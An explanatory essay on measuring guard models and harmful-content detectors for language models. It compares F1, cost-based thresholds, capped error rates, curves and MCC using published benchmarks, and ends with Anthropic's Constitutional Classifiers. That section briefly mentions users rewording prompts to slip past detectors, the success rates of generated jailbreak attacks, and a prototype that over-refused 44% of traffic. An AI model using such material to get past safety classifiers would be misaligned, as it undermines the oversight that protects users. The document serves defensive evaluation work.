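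One objection to choosing a threshold by cost is that operators can't put numbers on the costs of errors. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning*, a paper about breast radiotherapy, states that the gains and losses from decisions are unknown in most applications and impossible to measure. The operator of a guard model would have to weigh misses that might lead to a stolen password or a suicide against false positives that might leave a student without an answer. Puthiya Parambath and colleagues note that people usually prefer F1 to weighted accuracy when positive cases are rare and the problem has no natural cost ratio.

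But using F1 doesn't avoid choosing a cost ratio, because any threshold t on a calibrated probability implies that a miss is as bad as (1 − t)/t false positives. A default threshold of 0.5 implies that the two errors are equally bad. Another common choice is the threshold that maximizes the Youden index (recall + specificity − 1). *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) uses this method for classifiers that guard language models. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, point out that it implicitly makes the prevalence the best threshold. A miss then counts as much as one false positive on a test set that is half harmful, and as much as 999 at a prevalence of 0.1%. The ratio therefore depends on how someone built the test set, so an operator has little reason to accept it, even if choosing another is hard.

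When review capacity is fixed, an operator doesn't need to decide on a cost ratio. If reviewers can read 20,000 messages a day, the operator can send them the 20,000 most likely to be harmful. Assel and Vickers argue that a doctor who can't compare the harm of a biopsy with the harm of a late diagnosis can't use a cancer prediction model at all, because the predicted risk would mean nothing to them, but this is too strong when capacity is fixed. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) recommends measures of ranking quality for fixed-capacity decisions, such as allocating intensive-care beds.

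An operator without a fixed capacity still doesn't need to know exactly how many false positives are as bad as one miss. To choose between Detectors B and C when one message in 1,000 is harmful, the operator only needs to know whether a miss is worse than 685 false positives. An operator unsure whether the figure is 50 or 300 can choose Detector B, because both are below 685.

### Comparing detectors over a range of costs

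Medical researchers have a standard method for such comparisons called decision curve analysis, which is based on a measure called net benefit. Vickers and Elkin introduced it in 2006. According to *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, they wanted a method that was more informative about clinical value than the usual statistical measures and less unwieldy than a full decision analysis.

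The analyst first asks for the lowest probability of disease at which a doctor or patient would act. A doctor who would order a biopsy at a 10% risk of cancer accepts nine unnecessary biopsies for each cancer found, so a false positive counts one ninth as much as a true positive. With t for this threshold probability and N for the number of cases:

Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t)

The result is in units of true positives. Suppose one in 1,000 messages is harmful, and an operator would flag any message with at least a 1% chance of being harmful. Detector B's net benefit is then 477 per million messages, equivalent to catching 477 harmful messages with no false positives. Detector C's is about −1,200, so it would be better to flag nothing, which has a net benefit of zero. With a threshold probability of 0.1%, Detector B's net benefit is 633 and Detector C's is 722. A decision curve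 plots these values over a range of threshold probabilities, next to the values for flagging everything and flagging nothing.

Assel and Vickers compared net benefit with F1 on four imaginary tests for a cancer that 20% of patients have. They assumed that doctors would order a biopsy once a patient's risk of cancer reached a threshold of 5% to 10%. The table gives the results for a 10% threshold.

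| Test | Recall | Specificity | F1 | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | 60% | 90% | 0.60 | 0.111 |
| Sensitive | 90% | 60% | 0.51 | 0.144 |
| Highly sensitive | 95% | 50% | 0.48 | 0.146 |
| Extremely sensitive | 99% | 47% | 0.48 | 0.151 |

F1 ranks the specific test first, although it misses 40% of cancers. Raising β to 3 puts all four tests in the same order as net benefit. But if only 12.5% of patients have the cancer, F3 still ranks the extremely sensitive test first, while net benefit ranks the sensitive one first. Per 10,000 patients, the extremely sensitive test would find about 113 more cancers but require 1,250 more biopsies, or 11 for each extra cancer, and these doctors accept no more than 10. Assel and Vickers conclude that nobody can rationally choose β in advance.

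Net benefit was bound to do well in this comparison, because its formula uses the same trade-off that determined which test was best. The example still shows that a fixed β can't represent a fixed cost ratio when prevalence changes, as prevalence can in real traffic.

Recent clinical guidance also favours net benefit. In *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (*The Lancet Digital Health*, December 2025), Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures by two criteria. A measure should, on average, score a model with the correct probabilities at least as well as any other model, and it should either be purely statistical or properly account for the costs of errors. Seventeen measures met both criteria, and F1 was the only one that met neither. Van Calster and colleagues recommend reporting a measure of clinical utility, such as net benefit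 with a decision curve, along with measures of how well the model ranks patients and how well its probabilities are calibrated.

Van Calster and colleagues illustrate the first criterion with ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Among 894 women, there were 23% more malignant tumours than the model had predicted. When the researchers corrected the model's probabilities, recall at the 10% threshold improved but precision fell, and the summary measures of classification, including F1, got markedly worse. A developer who judged the correction by F1 would have rejected it, even though it made the probabilities more accurate.

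They also show how to choose a range of thresholds. Discussions with clinicians from several countries produced threshold probabilities from 5% to 40% for advanced surgery. At 5%, a clinician accepts 19 unnecessary operations for each malignant tumour treated; at 40%, the clinician accepts only 1.5. Throughout this range, ADNEX had a higher net benefit than operating on everyone or on no one, so clinicians could agree the model was useful without agreeing on a threshold.

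Flores and colleagues suggest averaging the expected cost over the range if detectors rank differently in different parts of it. They tested this on models that predict breast cancer risk. Experts recommend preventive treatment at risk thresholds between 1.66% and 3%. One model, which they had tuned for a threshold of 2%, was the worst of four when they averaged over all possible thresholds, but the best within the recommended range.

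But an average can hide a disagreement. Suppose one adviser thinks a miss is as bad as 100 false positives and another thinks it is as bad as 5,000. When one message in 1,000 is harmful, the first should choose Detector B and the second Detector C. Averaging would select one detector, but the advisers would do better to discuss whether a miss is worse than 685 false positives.

### Capping one kind of error

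An operator can also set a maximum rate for one kind of error and minimise the other. This is the Neyman–Pearson rule, which was developed for testing hypotheses. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) recommends capping the more serious error. In medicine this is usually a missed disease, which can be fatal, while a false alarm causes anxiety and expense.

The rule doesn't require a cost ratio, a prevalence or calibrated probabilities. If an operator choosing among the three detectors allows a false positive rate of at most 2%, only Detector B qualifies. If the operator instead allows a miss rate of at most 10%, only Detector C does. The choice of detector can therefore depend on which error the operator caps.

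*Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) reports that classifiers tuned to keep the measured error rate under a cap are still likely to have true error rates well above it. Suppose a developer wants a false positive rate of at most 5% and sets the threshold so that the detector flags 35 of the 700 harmless test prompts. There is a slightly better than even chance that the true rate is above 5%. To be 95% confident that it is below 5%, the developer has to choose a threshold at which the detector flags only about 25 of the 700. The paper's method makes this kind of adjustment for any classifier that outputs scores.

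*Beyond Red-Teaming* describes an extreme version for guard models, which sets the threshold at the lowest score of any known harmful prompt. The detector then catches all of those prompts but can still miss new ones. With 300 known harmful prompts, the true miss rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, and higher if new attacks differ from the known ones.

The error rate that isn't capped can become very large. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) addresses this by letting a classifier leave some cases undecided, so that both error rates can be low among the cases it decides. A guard model that sends uncertain prompts to human reviewers works similarly, but the reviewers must then decide the hardest cases, and their errors count too.

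Van Calster and colleagues object to using a cap at all. They write that requiring at least 90% recall seems reasonable but can lead to very different decision thresholds depending on specificity and prevalence. Between Detectors B and C, a 10% cap on misses requires C at any prevalence. Many operators would accept C's extra false positives on the test set. But if one message in 1,000 is harmful, C produces about 194,000 more false positives than B per million messages. An operator who prefers a cap can calculate this figure for the expected traffic and relax the cap if the number is too high.

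## Reporting false positives and false negatives separately

An operator who compares costs or caps an error rate needs to know how many errors of each kind a detector makes. The usual argument for reporting the two kinds separately has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Misses and false positives harm different people.
2. How much worse one is than the other depends on how someone uses the detector, so the operator has to decide.
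3. An F-score doesn't determine the miss rate or the false positive rate.
4. A developer who reports only an F-score therefore withholds what the operator needs to decide.

### Testing the premises

False positives and false negatives usually harm different people, but not always. Someone in a mental-health crisis could suffer from a miss, and on another day the same person could be annoyed by a hotline number they didn't need. Both errors also harm the operator. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) write in *TWGuard* that false positives in their own deployments made the service worse for users and raised maintenance costs. The two error rates should be reported separately even when the same person bears both errors, because one error can still do more harm than the other. But choosing between the errors is harder when they affect different people. A patient can decide for herself whether the chance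 of catching a cancer is worth the risk of an unnecessary biopsy, but a chatbot user whose harmless question goes unanswered doesn't benefit from the harm the detector prevents elsewhere.

Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* supports the idea that which error is worse depends on the use. It advises social platforms and creative tools to favour letting safe content through, and clinical tools and child-safety systems to favour catching harm. One could argue that a regulator should set a minimum recall rather than leave the decision to operators alone, because the victims of a miss may be strangers to them. The regulator would still need both the false positive and false negative rates.

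Some guard models let the operator choose how to trade missed unsafe texts against false alarms. Alibaba's Qwen Guard, for example, can label a text safe, unsafe or controversial. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested it and 13 other models on 79,331 texts, 54.7% of them unsafe. When "controversial" was counted as unsafe, Qwen Guard caught 84% of the unsafe texts and flagged about 46% of the safe ones, a rate calculated from its precision. When "controversial" was counted as safe, it caught 47% and flagged about 7%. The first setting had the higher F1, 0.756 against 0.613, but a creative-writing service could reasonably prefer the second because it flags fewer safe texts.

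The premise that an F-score doesn't determine the two rates is true, although a high score does limit them. If a share q of the test cases is harmful and F1 is F, then:

Miss rate ≤ 2(1 − F) / (2 − F)

False positive rate ≤ (2(1 − F) / F) × q / (1 − q)

If a detector has an F1 of 0.96 on a test set that is 20% harmful, its miss rate can be at most 7.7%, which it reaches if it has no false positives. Its false positive rate can be at most 2.1%, which it reaches if it has no misses. Chu and colleagues trained three versions of a guard model for Taiwanese users on different mixes of data and tested them on 133 harmful and 532 harmless prompts. The three versions cover most of both ranges. The counts below follow from the published rates.

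| Training data | Misses | False positives | Miss rate | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural mix, 7% harmful | 8 | 1 | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.965 |
| Half harmful, with generated examples | 5 | 5 | 3.8% | 0.9% | 0.962 |
| Half harmful, without generated examples | 3 | 9 | 2.3% | 1.7% | 0.956 |

The F1 scores differ by less than 0.01, but the third version's false positive rate is nine times the first's. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the first version would wrongly flag about 1,900 prompts per million and the third about 16,900. The third would also catch about 38 more harmful prompts per million. Chu and colleagues call false positive control the most practically meaningful difference between the versions.

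The conclusion therefore applies to a developer who publishes only an F-score. F-scores needn't be dropped, since a developer can publish precision, recall and the class sizes with them.

### What happened at the Message Understanding Conferences

In 1993, a year after naming the F-measure, the organisers of the Message Understanding Conferences made it, precision and recall "unofficial" metrics at MUC-5, the fifth conference, and ranked systems by an error rate instead. One reason Chinchor and Sundheim give is that the F-measure had become "the one metric of focus". It had been introduced to rank systems, but people had begun using it in place of precision and recall. They thought this weakened two advantages of reporting precision and recall, which showed the tension between missing and spurious answers and made readers look at more than one dimension of performance.

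The organisers also had reasons that had little to do with the F-measure. They wanted to count a wrong answer as a separate kind of error, whereas precision and recall treat it as a missing answer plus a spurious one. Some systems were also approaching 50% precision and recall, and the organisers thought developers would work harder on the remaining failures if the official figure was an error rate.

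The replacement was another single number, called error per response fill. Leaving aside partly correct answers, it is:

Error = (wrong + missing + spurious) / (correct + wrong + missing + spurious)

Chinchor and Sundheim knew that a single error score could hide differences between systems. They made up three example systems that all had an error of 73%, although one left out none of the expected answers and another left out 44%. To tell such systems apart, they published separate rates for missing, spurious and wrong answers alongside the official error score.

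The new measure ranked the systems in the same order as the F-measure, so the conference results don't suggest that the F-measure had misled anyone about which system was best. The new measure's only advantage was that it showed a statistically significant difference between four more pairs of systems.

This agreement is not very surprising. If there are no wrong answers, only missing and spurious ones, the new error is exactly one minus F-star, and F-star always ranks systems in the same order as F1. The two measures can disagree only because the F-measure counts a wrong answer twice and the error rate counts it once. MUC-5 is therefore good evidence that replacing one summary measure with a similar one changes a ranking little, but it is almost no evidence about the value of the separate rates, which were never meant to rank systems.

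At the next conference, in 1995, the organisers went back to recall and precision as the basic measures for all four tasks, according to Chinchor and Dungca's *Four Scorers and Seven Years Ago*. Error per response fill was one of several additional measures for three of the tasks.

### Curves and the areas under them

Separate false positive and false negative rates describe a detector at only one threshold. To show its performance at all thresholds, researchers draw curves. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold falls, and a precision-recall curve plots precision against recall.

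The five groups of prompts from which Detector A's threshold came earlier give five points on each curve:

| Lowest probability flagged | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 66.7% | 7.1% | 80.0% |
| 0.5 | 83.3% | 14.3% | 71.4% |
| 0.3 | 93.3% | 24.3% | 62.2% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 50.0% | 46.2% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 30.0% |

Many papers then reduce the curve to the area under it. The area under a ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting as half. It is 0.5 for a detector that scores cases at random and 1 for a perfect one. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives an area of 0.914.

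A detector with a high ROC area can be nearly useless at the false positive rate an operator needs. This one has an area of 0.914, but 82% of that area lies at false positive rates above 24%, where few operators would run a safeguard. Suppose an operator can accept flagging only 1% of harmless prompts, or 7 of the 700. The highest threshold flags 250 prompts, 50 of them harmless, so the operator would have to pick 35 of the 250 at random. On average, these would include 7 harmless prompts and 28 harmful ones, for a recall of 9%.

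The area under a precision-recall curve doesn't count true negatives, and it depends on prevalence. Multiplying the precision in each row of the table by the gain in recall and adding up the results gives an area of 0.75. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, the same calculation would give 0.008, while the ROC area would still be 0.914. The precision-recall area therefore shows more clearly than the ROC area when most flags will be wrong, but it also averages over thresholds the operator won't use. In the test of the Taiwanese guard model, the two versions trained on half-harmful data had precision-recall areas of 0.950 and 0.952, although one wrongly flagged nearly twice as many prompts as the other at the threshold in use.

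The area under a curve is most useful when nobody knows the threshold yet. Chu and colleagues used one to check that further training had improved their model's ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts, rather than just shifted its threshold. Hand and colleagues accept this kind of use but warn that a ranking by area may not hold once an operator adopts a particular threshold, or if only a narrow range of thresholds is practical.

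### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

A simple alternative is to compare one point on each detector's ROC curve. The evaluator sets each detector's threshold so that it flags, say, 1% of the harmless test cases, and then compares recall. Each detector then puts the same burden on harmless users, and none benefits from its default threshold.

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, report separate false positive and false negative rates for a guard model they built for finance, medicine and law. Their test set has 2,275 prompts and prompt-response pairs. The main comparison uses only F1, but an appendix gives both error rates and the recall at two fixed false positive rates. The table compares their model with WildGuard, an open guard model from the Allen Institute for AI.

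| | ExpGuard, prompts | WildGuard, prompts | ExpGuard, responses | WildGuard, responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.933 | 0.844 | 0.927 | 0.774 |
| Recall at 1% false positive rate | 86.2% | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| Recall at 5% false positive rate | 91.3% | 78.2% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| Miss rate, default threshold | 10.5% | 24.7% | 10.5% | 37.1% |
| False positive rate, default threshold | 2.4% | 3.2% | 6.8% | 1.1% |

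On responses, ExpGuard is ahead by 0.153 in F1. Most of the difference comes from how readily each model flags responses by default. ExpGuard flags harmless ones about six times as often as WildGuard does (last row), so it also catches more harmful ones. At a false positive rate of 1%, the two models catch the same share of harmful responses on average, though ExpGuard does slightly worse on medical and legal responses and better on financial ones. An operator who could tolerate a rate of 5% would still gain a little from ExpGuard.

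ExpGuard's lead on prompts is clearer at a fixed false positive rate. It leads by 0.089 in F1, and by 19 percentage points in recall when the false positive rate is 1%. The prompt results are also the easiest to act on, because ExpGuard produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives at the default thresholds.

The same appendix contains a larger reversal. On the prompts in Aegis 2.0, a public test set labelled by people, WildGuard's F1 is 0.808 and that of Meta's Llama Guard 3 is 0.764. But WildGuard's default threshold flags 41% of the harmless prompts, and when the threshold is raised until only 1% are flagged, WildGuard catches just 4.6% of the harmful ones. Llama Guard 3 catches 44.1% at the same false positive rate.

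Recall at a fixed false positive rate is also flawed, because a few unusual harmless cases can determine it. The percentages that Choi and colleagues publish are consistent with 204 harmless financial responses, 187 medical and 124 legal ones. A limit of 1% allows two false positives in finance and one in each of the other fields, so a single harmless response with a very high score could raise the threshold and cut recall sharply. The tied figures of 64.2% are each an average of three such recalls, and a slightly different sample might well have separated them.

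Someone also has to choose the fixed false positive rate, and 1% is a convention rather than a safe level. If one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, 92% of the flags from a detector with ExpGuard's 86.2% recall at a 1% false positive rate would be false positives. Operators of a service where harm is very rare would want to know the recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% or lower, and measuring that takes thousands of harmless test cases.

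### Whether recall is the critical measure

Harsh and colleagues go beyond asking for separate rates and rank their 14 models by recall. They call recall the critical metric for safety because missing harmful content poses a greater risk than flagging safe content. On that basis, they name Qwen Guard the best model.

Ranking detectors by recall alone doesn't work, because a detector that flags every text would come first with a recall of 100%. Its F1 on this test set would be 0.707, higher than that of 8 of the 14 models. The table shows some of the results, with false positive rates calculated from the published precision and recall. MCC is the Matthews correlation coefficient, explained below.

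| | Recall | False positive rate | F1 | Balanced accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything | 100% | 100% | 0.707 | 0.500 | undefined |
| Qwen Guard | 84.0% | 46.0% | 0.756 | 0.689 | 0.400 |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 31.2% | 0.761 | 0.730 | 0.462 |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 24.1% | 0.693 | 0.698 | 0.395 |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 53.7% | 0.578 | 0.525 | 0.050 |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 11.9% | 0.586 | 0.668 | 0.364 |

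(The paper lists the balanced accuracy figures as areas under the ROC curve. For a model that answers only "safe" or "unsafe", the curve has a single point between its two ends, and the area under it equals balanced accuracy.)

PoliteGuard is a small classifier trained to recognise impolite text. It flagged 59% of the unsafe texts and 54% of the safe ones, so its flags barely distinguished the two. It still ranks above ShieldGemma on recall, even though ShieldGemma flagged unsafe texts nearly four times as often as safe ones.

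If a miss is worse than a false positive, an evaluator should give misses more weight in the ranking, but that doesn't justify ignoring false positives. Compared with Nvidia's Nemotron Safety, Qwen Guard wrongly flags about 1.8 more safe texts on this test set for each extra unsafe text it catches. Many operators would accept that. If one text in 1,000 were unsafe, the same error rates would produce about 2,200 more false positives for each extra catch, which far fewer operators would accept.

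These false positive rates probably overstate what ordinary users would experience. All the safe texts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset in which an automatic tool had given each text toxicity scores between 0 and 1. Harsh and colleagues called a text safe if its highest score was at most 0.5. By their counts, 79% of the safe texts scored above 0.3. A model that flags many of these borderline texts might rarely flag a question about cooking. Harsh and colleagues acknowledge that using a single source of safe texts may bias the results.

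The choice of 0.5 as the cut-off also affects F1. With a cut-off of 0.3, 90.6% of all the texts would count as unsafe, and Qwen Guard's F1 would be 0.819, below the 0.951 for flagging everything. With a cut-off of 0.7, its F1 would fall to 0.494 but would be higher than the 0.39 for flagging everything.

The warning about cautious-looking models is still useful. ShieldGemma had the highest precision of the 14 models (82%) but missed more than half of the unsafe texts. An operator who chose a model by precision would have learned this only after deployment.

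### Single numbers that count true negatives

Some critics of F1 want to replace it with a single number that includes true negatives. One option is balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. HiveTrace's *Methodology* explains that a public leaderboard of guard models uses another, the harmonic mean of the same two rates. The lower rate pulls this score down, as in F1, and a detector that flags everything or nothing scores zero.

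The Matthews correlation coefficient is the ordinary correlation between the true labels and the detector's decisions, with "harmful" and "flagged" written as 1 and "harmless" and "passed" as 0. With TN for true negatives, it is:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect detector and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to harm. It is undefined for a detector that flags everything or nothing, though software often reports 0 in those cases. Unlike F1, it stays the same if the evaluator treats harmless prompts, rather than harmful ones, as the positive class.

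All three measures separate the detectors that tied on F1, but they disagree about which is best:

| | Detector A | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.769 | 0.769 | 0.769 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.845 | 0.816 | 0.861 |
| Harmonic mean of recall and specificity | 0.845 | 0.783 | 0.855 |
| MCC | 0.663 | 0.716 | 0.669 |
| MCC if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful | 0.062 | 0.151 | 0.056 |

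Detector C is best by two of the measures and Detector B by the third. None of the measures accounts for the operator's situation, so they aren't enough to decide which detector to use.

Each measure also gives similar scores to very different detectors. Balanced accuracy and the harmonic mean don't change if recall and specificity are swapped. Detector B makes 105 misses and 12 false positives on the test set. A detector with those two rates swapped would get the same score on both measures but make about 5 misses and 245 false positives. Neither measure depends on prevalence.

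MCC does fall when harm is rare, but like F1, it can hide which kind of error a model makes more often. In the comparison of 14 models, Qwen Guard and DuoGuard have nearly the same MCC (0.400 and 0.395), but Qwen Guard misses 16% of unsafe texts and flags 46% of safe ones, while DuoGuard misses 36% and flags 24%. In most applications an operator would clearly prefer one of the two, but which one depends on the application.

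These measures are better than F1 for checking whether a detector has learned anything. PoliteGuard's failure is obvious from its MCC of 0.050 but not from its F1 of 0.578. For choosing between competent detectors, these measures have the same basic limitation as F1.

### The case for keeping F1

F1 is useful for roughly ranking candidates. If one detector makes fewer errors of both kinds than another on the same test set, it always has the higher F1, as with ExpGuard and WildGuard on prompts. A team with 50 candidates can use F1 to discard the obviously weak ones, then look at both error rates for the rest. The ranking should include the always-flag baseline. Every candidate should also use a sensible threshold, or the team may discard a good detector because of a poor setting.

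Tuning is a stronger reason for using a single number. Software that compares hundreds of versions of a detector needs a single objective to choose between them, because a person can't judge every trade-off between false positives and false negatives. But an operator who knows the acceptable false positive rate can have the software maximise recall at that rate instead of F1. F1 makes most sense for tuning when the developer doesn't know who will use the detector or how.

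Defenders can also argue that if everyone reports F1, a developer can't choose from ten measures and emphasise whichever one favours their product. Hand and colleagues repeat a warning from another researcher, Parker, that people can "engineer" better performance by picking the right measure.

The appendix to *ExpGuard* shows that the concern about selective reporting is reasonable. When Choi and colleagues summarise their extra results, they mention their model's low miss rates and its 86.2% recall on prompts, but not its tie with WildGuard on responses, which appears only in the tables. Readers can still find the tie there. If the paper had reported only F1, they would have seen a lead of 0.153 and had no way to question it. Developers who report only F1 can also still choose the threshold, the test sets and how to treat labels such as "controversial". A fixed list of measures that everyone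 reports would limit selective reporting better than a single measure does.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, tested guard models in partnership with Nvidia. It first reports average F1 on three public test sets, and then gives recall and specificity because F1 "does not show where the errors come from".

This order is sensible for readers who want a quick overview, but the average needs care. In ToxicChat, one of the three sets, about 7% of the prompts are toxic, while in XSTest, another of the sets, 44% are unsafe. A detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.70 on ToxicChat and 0.92 on XSTest. The averages are comparable between models because every model faces the same prompts, but a low score on ToxicChat doesn't mean a model is worse at recognising toxic prompts. The separate charts for recall and specificity avoid this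 problem. Artificial Analysis advises operators in high-stakes fields to give more weight to recall on the harms in their field than to overall F1.

### What a usable report contains

A report that supports a deployment decision should state the threshold first, because the other figures depend on it. If the model has more than two labels, the report should also say how the developer treated the middle labels. It should then give the raw counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. Readers can use these to calculate every measure in this section except the areas under curves and the recall at other thresholds.

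Both error rates should have intervals. Detector C missed 20 of 300 harmful prompts, or 6.7%, but another 300 prompts of the same kind would probably have given a somewhat different figure. A 95% interval runs from 4.4% to 10.1%. This interval, from a method by the statistician Wilson, contains every true miss rate p that satisfies:

|measured rate − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The more familiar method substitutes the measured rate for p on the right-hand side. It works poorly when errors are few, and with no misses it gives an interval of zero width, as if the detector could never miss. In that case the evaluator can use the 3/n bound.

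A short report on Detectors B and C could look like this:

| | Detector B | Detector C |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 105 of 300 | 20 of 300 |
| Miss rate (95% interval) | 35.0% (29.8% to 40.6%) | 6.7% (4.4% to 10.1%) |
| False positives | 12 of 700 | 148 of 700 |
| False positive rate (95% interval) | 1.7% (1.0% to 3.0%) | 21.1% (18.3% to 24.3%) |
| Precision if one prompt in 1,000 is harmful | 3.7% (2.1% to 6.2%) | 0.44% (0.38% to 0.51%) |

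The range for precision uses the two ends of the interval for the false positive rate and keeps recall at its measured value. The intervals for B and C are far apart, so the sample is large enough to show that they make different errors. Published comparisons aren't always so clear. Chu and colleagues describe the drop in false positive rate from 0.9% to 0.2% as roughly a fivefold reduction, but the number of false positives fell from five to one. The 95% intervals for the two rates are 0.4% to 2.2% and 0.03% to 1.1%, so the true improvement could be much smaller. HiveTrace publishes no intervals or sample sizes for its leaderboard and cautions that small differences in rank may not be statistically significant.

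Results by category matter because an overall rate can hide a gap in coverage. In the comparison of 14 models, EthicalEye, a multilingual toxicity classifier, had an overall recall of 60%, but it caught 92% of the profanity and 19% of the violent content. Qwen Guard missed about 2% of the texts on suicide and self-harm but 27% of the threats.

Splitting the results also leaves fewer cases in each category, which makes confidence intervals more important. Only 173 texts in that comparison concerned suicide or self-harm. Qwen Guard missed about four of them and another model, MD-Judge, missed one. The confidence intervals for their miss rates are 0.9% to 5.8% and 0.1% to 3.2%, respectively. These results aren't enough to show that MD-Judge is better at catching such texts. Even a model that missed none of the 173 could have a true miss rate of about 1.7%.

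Confidence intervals account for sampling error, but not for wrong labels or for traffic that differs from the test set, so evaluators should also report who labelled the cases and where the cases came from. For *ExpGuard*, authors with banking experience checked the financial labels, but three language models produced the medical and legal labels, and no experts in those fields checked them. A narrow interval around a miss rate for medical prompts would therefore overstate how precisely that rate is known.

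The last item is the precision to expect in use. A developer with many customers can't know how common harmful prompts are in each one's traffic, but can calculate precision for several rates. For Detector B, precision rises from the 3.7% in the table to 28% if one prompt in 100 is harmful, and to 81% if one in 10 is. An operator who roughly knows the rate in their own traffic can then estimate how many false alarms reviewers will have to read.

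## How detectors guarding AI models are measured in practice

Detectors B and C have a full table of errors because someone labelled all 1,000 test prompts. The developer of a public AI model has no labels for most of its traffic, and some users keep rewriting a prompt until it gets past the detector. Anthropic has published measurements made under these conditions for its Constitutional Classifiers, which are meant to stop its Claude models from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

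*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first generation. The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and block. The rules allow explanations of the properties of household chemicals, for example, but not of how to purify restricted ones. A language model writes training examples for each rule, and the researchers use them to train two classifiers. One reads the user's prompt. The other reads Claude's answer as Claude writes it and cuts it off as soon as the classifier's score passes a threshold.

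The researchers built a prototype that favoured recall so heavily that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Its F-score might not have looked alarming, because on a test set where half the examples are harmful, a detector with perfect recall and a 44% false positive rate has an F1 of 0.82.

For the next version, which covered only chemical weapons, Sharma and colleagues tried many pairs of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the pair that caught the most test attacks within three limits on false positives. The system could flag at most 5% of single-turn queries from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On WildChat's multi-turn queries, the share it flagged could exceed the share an unguarded model refused by at most 0.5 percentage points. Its score on OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, could rise by at most five points.

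This is the Neyman–Pearson rule with the cap on false positives, although misses are surely the more serious error for chemical weapons. A cap on false positives will probably still hold next month, because harmless traffic changes little, whereas a cap on misses would hold only for attacks like those in the test set.

Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that classifiers guarding a model reduced the success rate of a large set of generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased computing costs by 23.7%. In a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers raised the share refused by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations. This rise was not statistically significant, so the sample was too small to measure the added refusals precisely.

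*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor, which flagged 0.05% of queries during a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a shadow deployment, a system runs alongside the live one so that its developers can see what it would do. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% and reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%.

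Much of that 87% probably comes from stricter thresholds and a different way of counting, rather than from a better classifier. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt a first-generation system for their own tests, they set its thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a much tighter limit than the ones from 2025. The rebuilt system refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the new design cut refusals by about a third. The first headline figure also measures a rise in refused conversations, while the second is a share of queries.

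### What a refusal rate measures

To calculate F1 on live traffic, Anthropic would need to know how many flags were correct and how many harmful queries got through, but it knows only the number of flags. Developers use the refusal rate, which is the number of flags divided by the number of queries, as a stand-in for the false positive rate.

The refusal rate is a fair substitute for the false positive rate when harmful queries are much rarer than flags. Out of a million queries, a refusal rate of 0.05% gives 500 flags. If 10 of them are correct, the other 490 are false positives, a rate of 0.049%. If 400 are correct, the false positive rate is only 0.01%, a fifth of the refusal rate. The number of false positives can't exceed the number of flags, so a developer who wants to reassure harmless users can safely quote the number of flags.

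Anthropic calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all queries refused. Requests for help with weapons of mass destruction are probably rare enough for the two rates to be close, although the paper gives no estimate. The difference could be large for a detector of insults or spam, which are far more common.

A low refusal rate is no evidence that a detector catches anything, because switching the detector off brings the rate to zero. The rate has to be reported with a separate measure of recall, which for these classifiers comes from deliberate attacks. Combining the two into an F1 would mean inventing a figure for how common harmful conversations are. If the first-generation system had a recall of 95.6% and a false positive rate of 0.38%, its F1 would be 0.98 on a test set that was half attacks and 0.005 on traffic where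 one conversation in 100,000 was harmful.

An average over all traffic can also hide a high refusal rate for a few people. If 1% of queries were about chemistry or biology and all the refusals fell on them, an overall refusal rate of 0.05% would mean a rate of 5% for those queries. Sharma and colleagues found that the increase in false positives was more noticeable on chemistry questions than on general traffic. The choice of constitution also affects the false positive rate. With rules covering all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone, the same training method gave a rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic.

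### Measuring recall with people who choose their inputs

Only 4.4% of the generated attacks succeeded against the guarded model, so its recall on that fixed set was 95.6%. Some of that recall came from Claude's own training, since the unguarded model already refused 14% of the attacks. The classifiers stopped about 95% of the attacks that would have worked without them.

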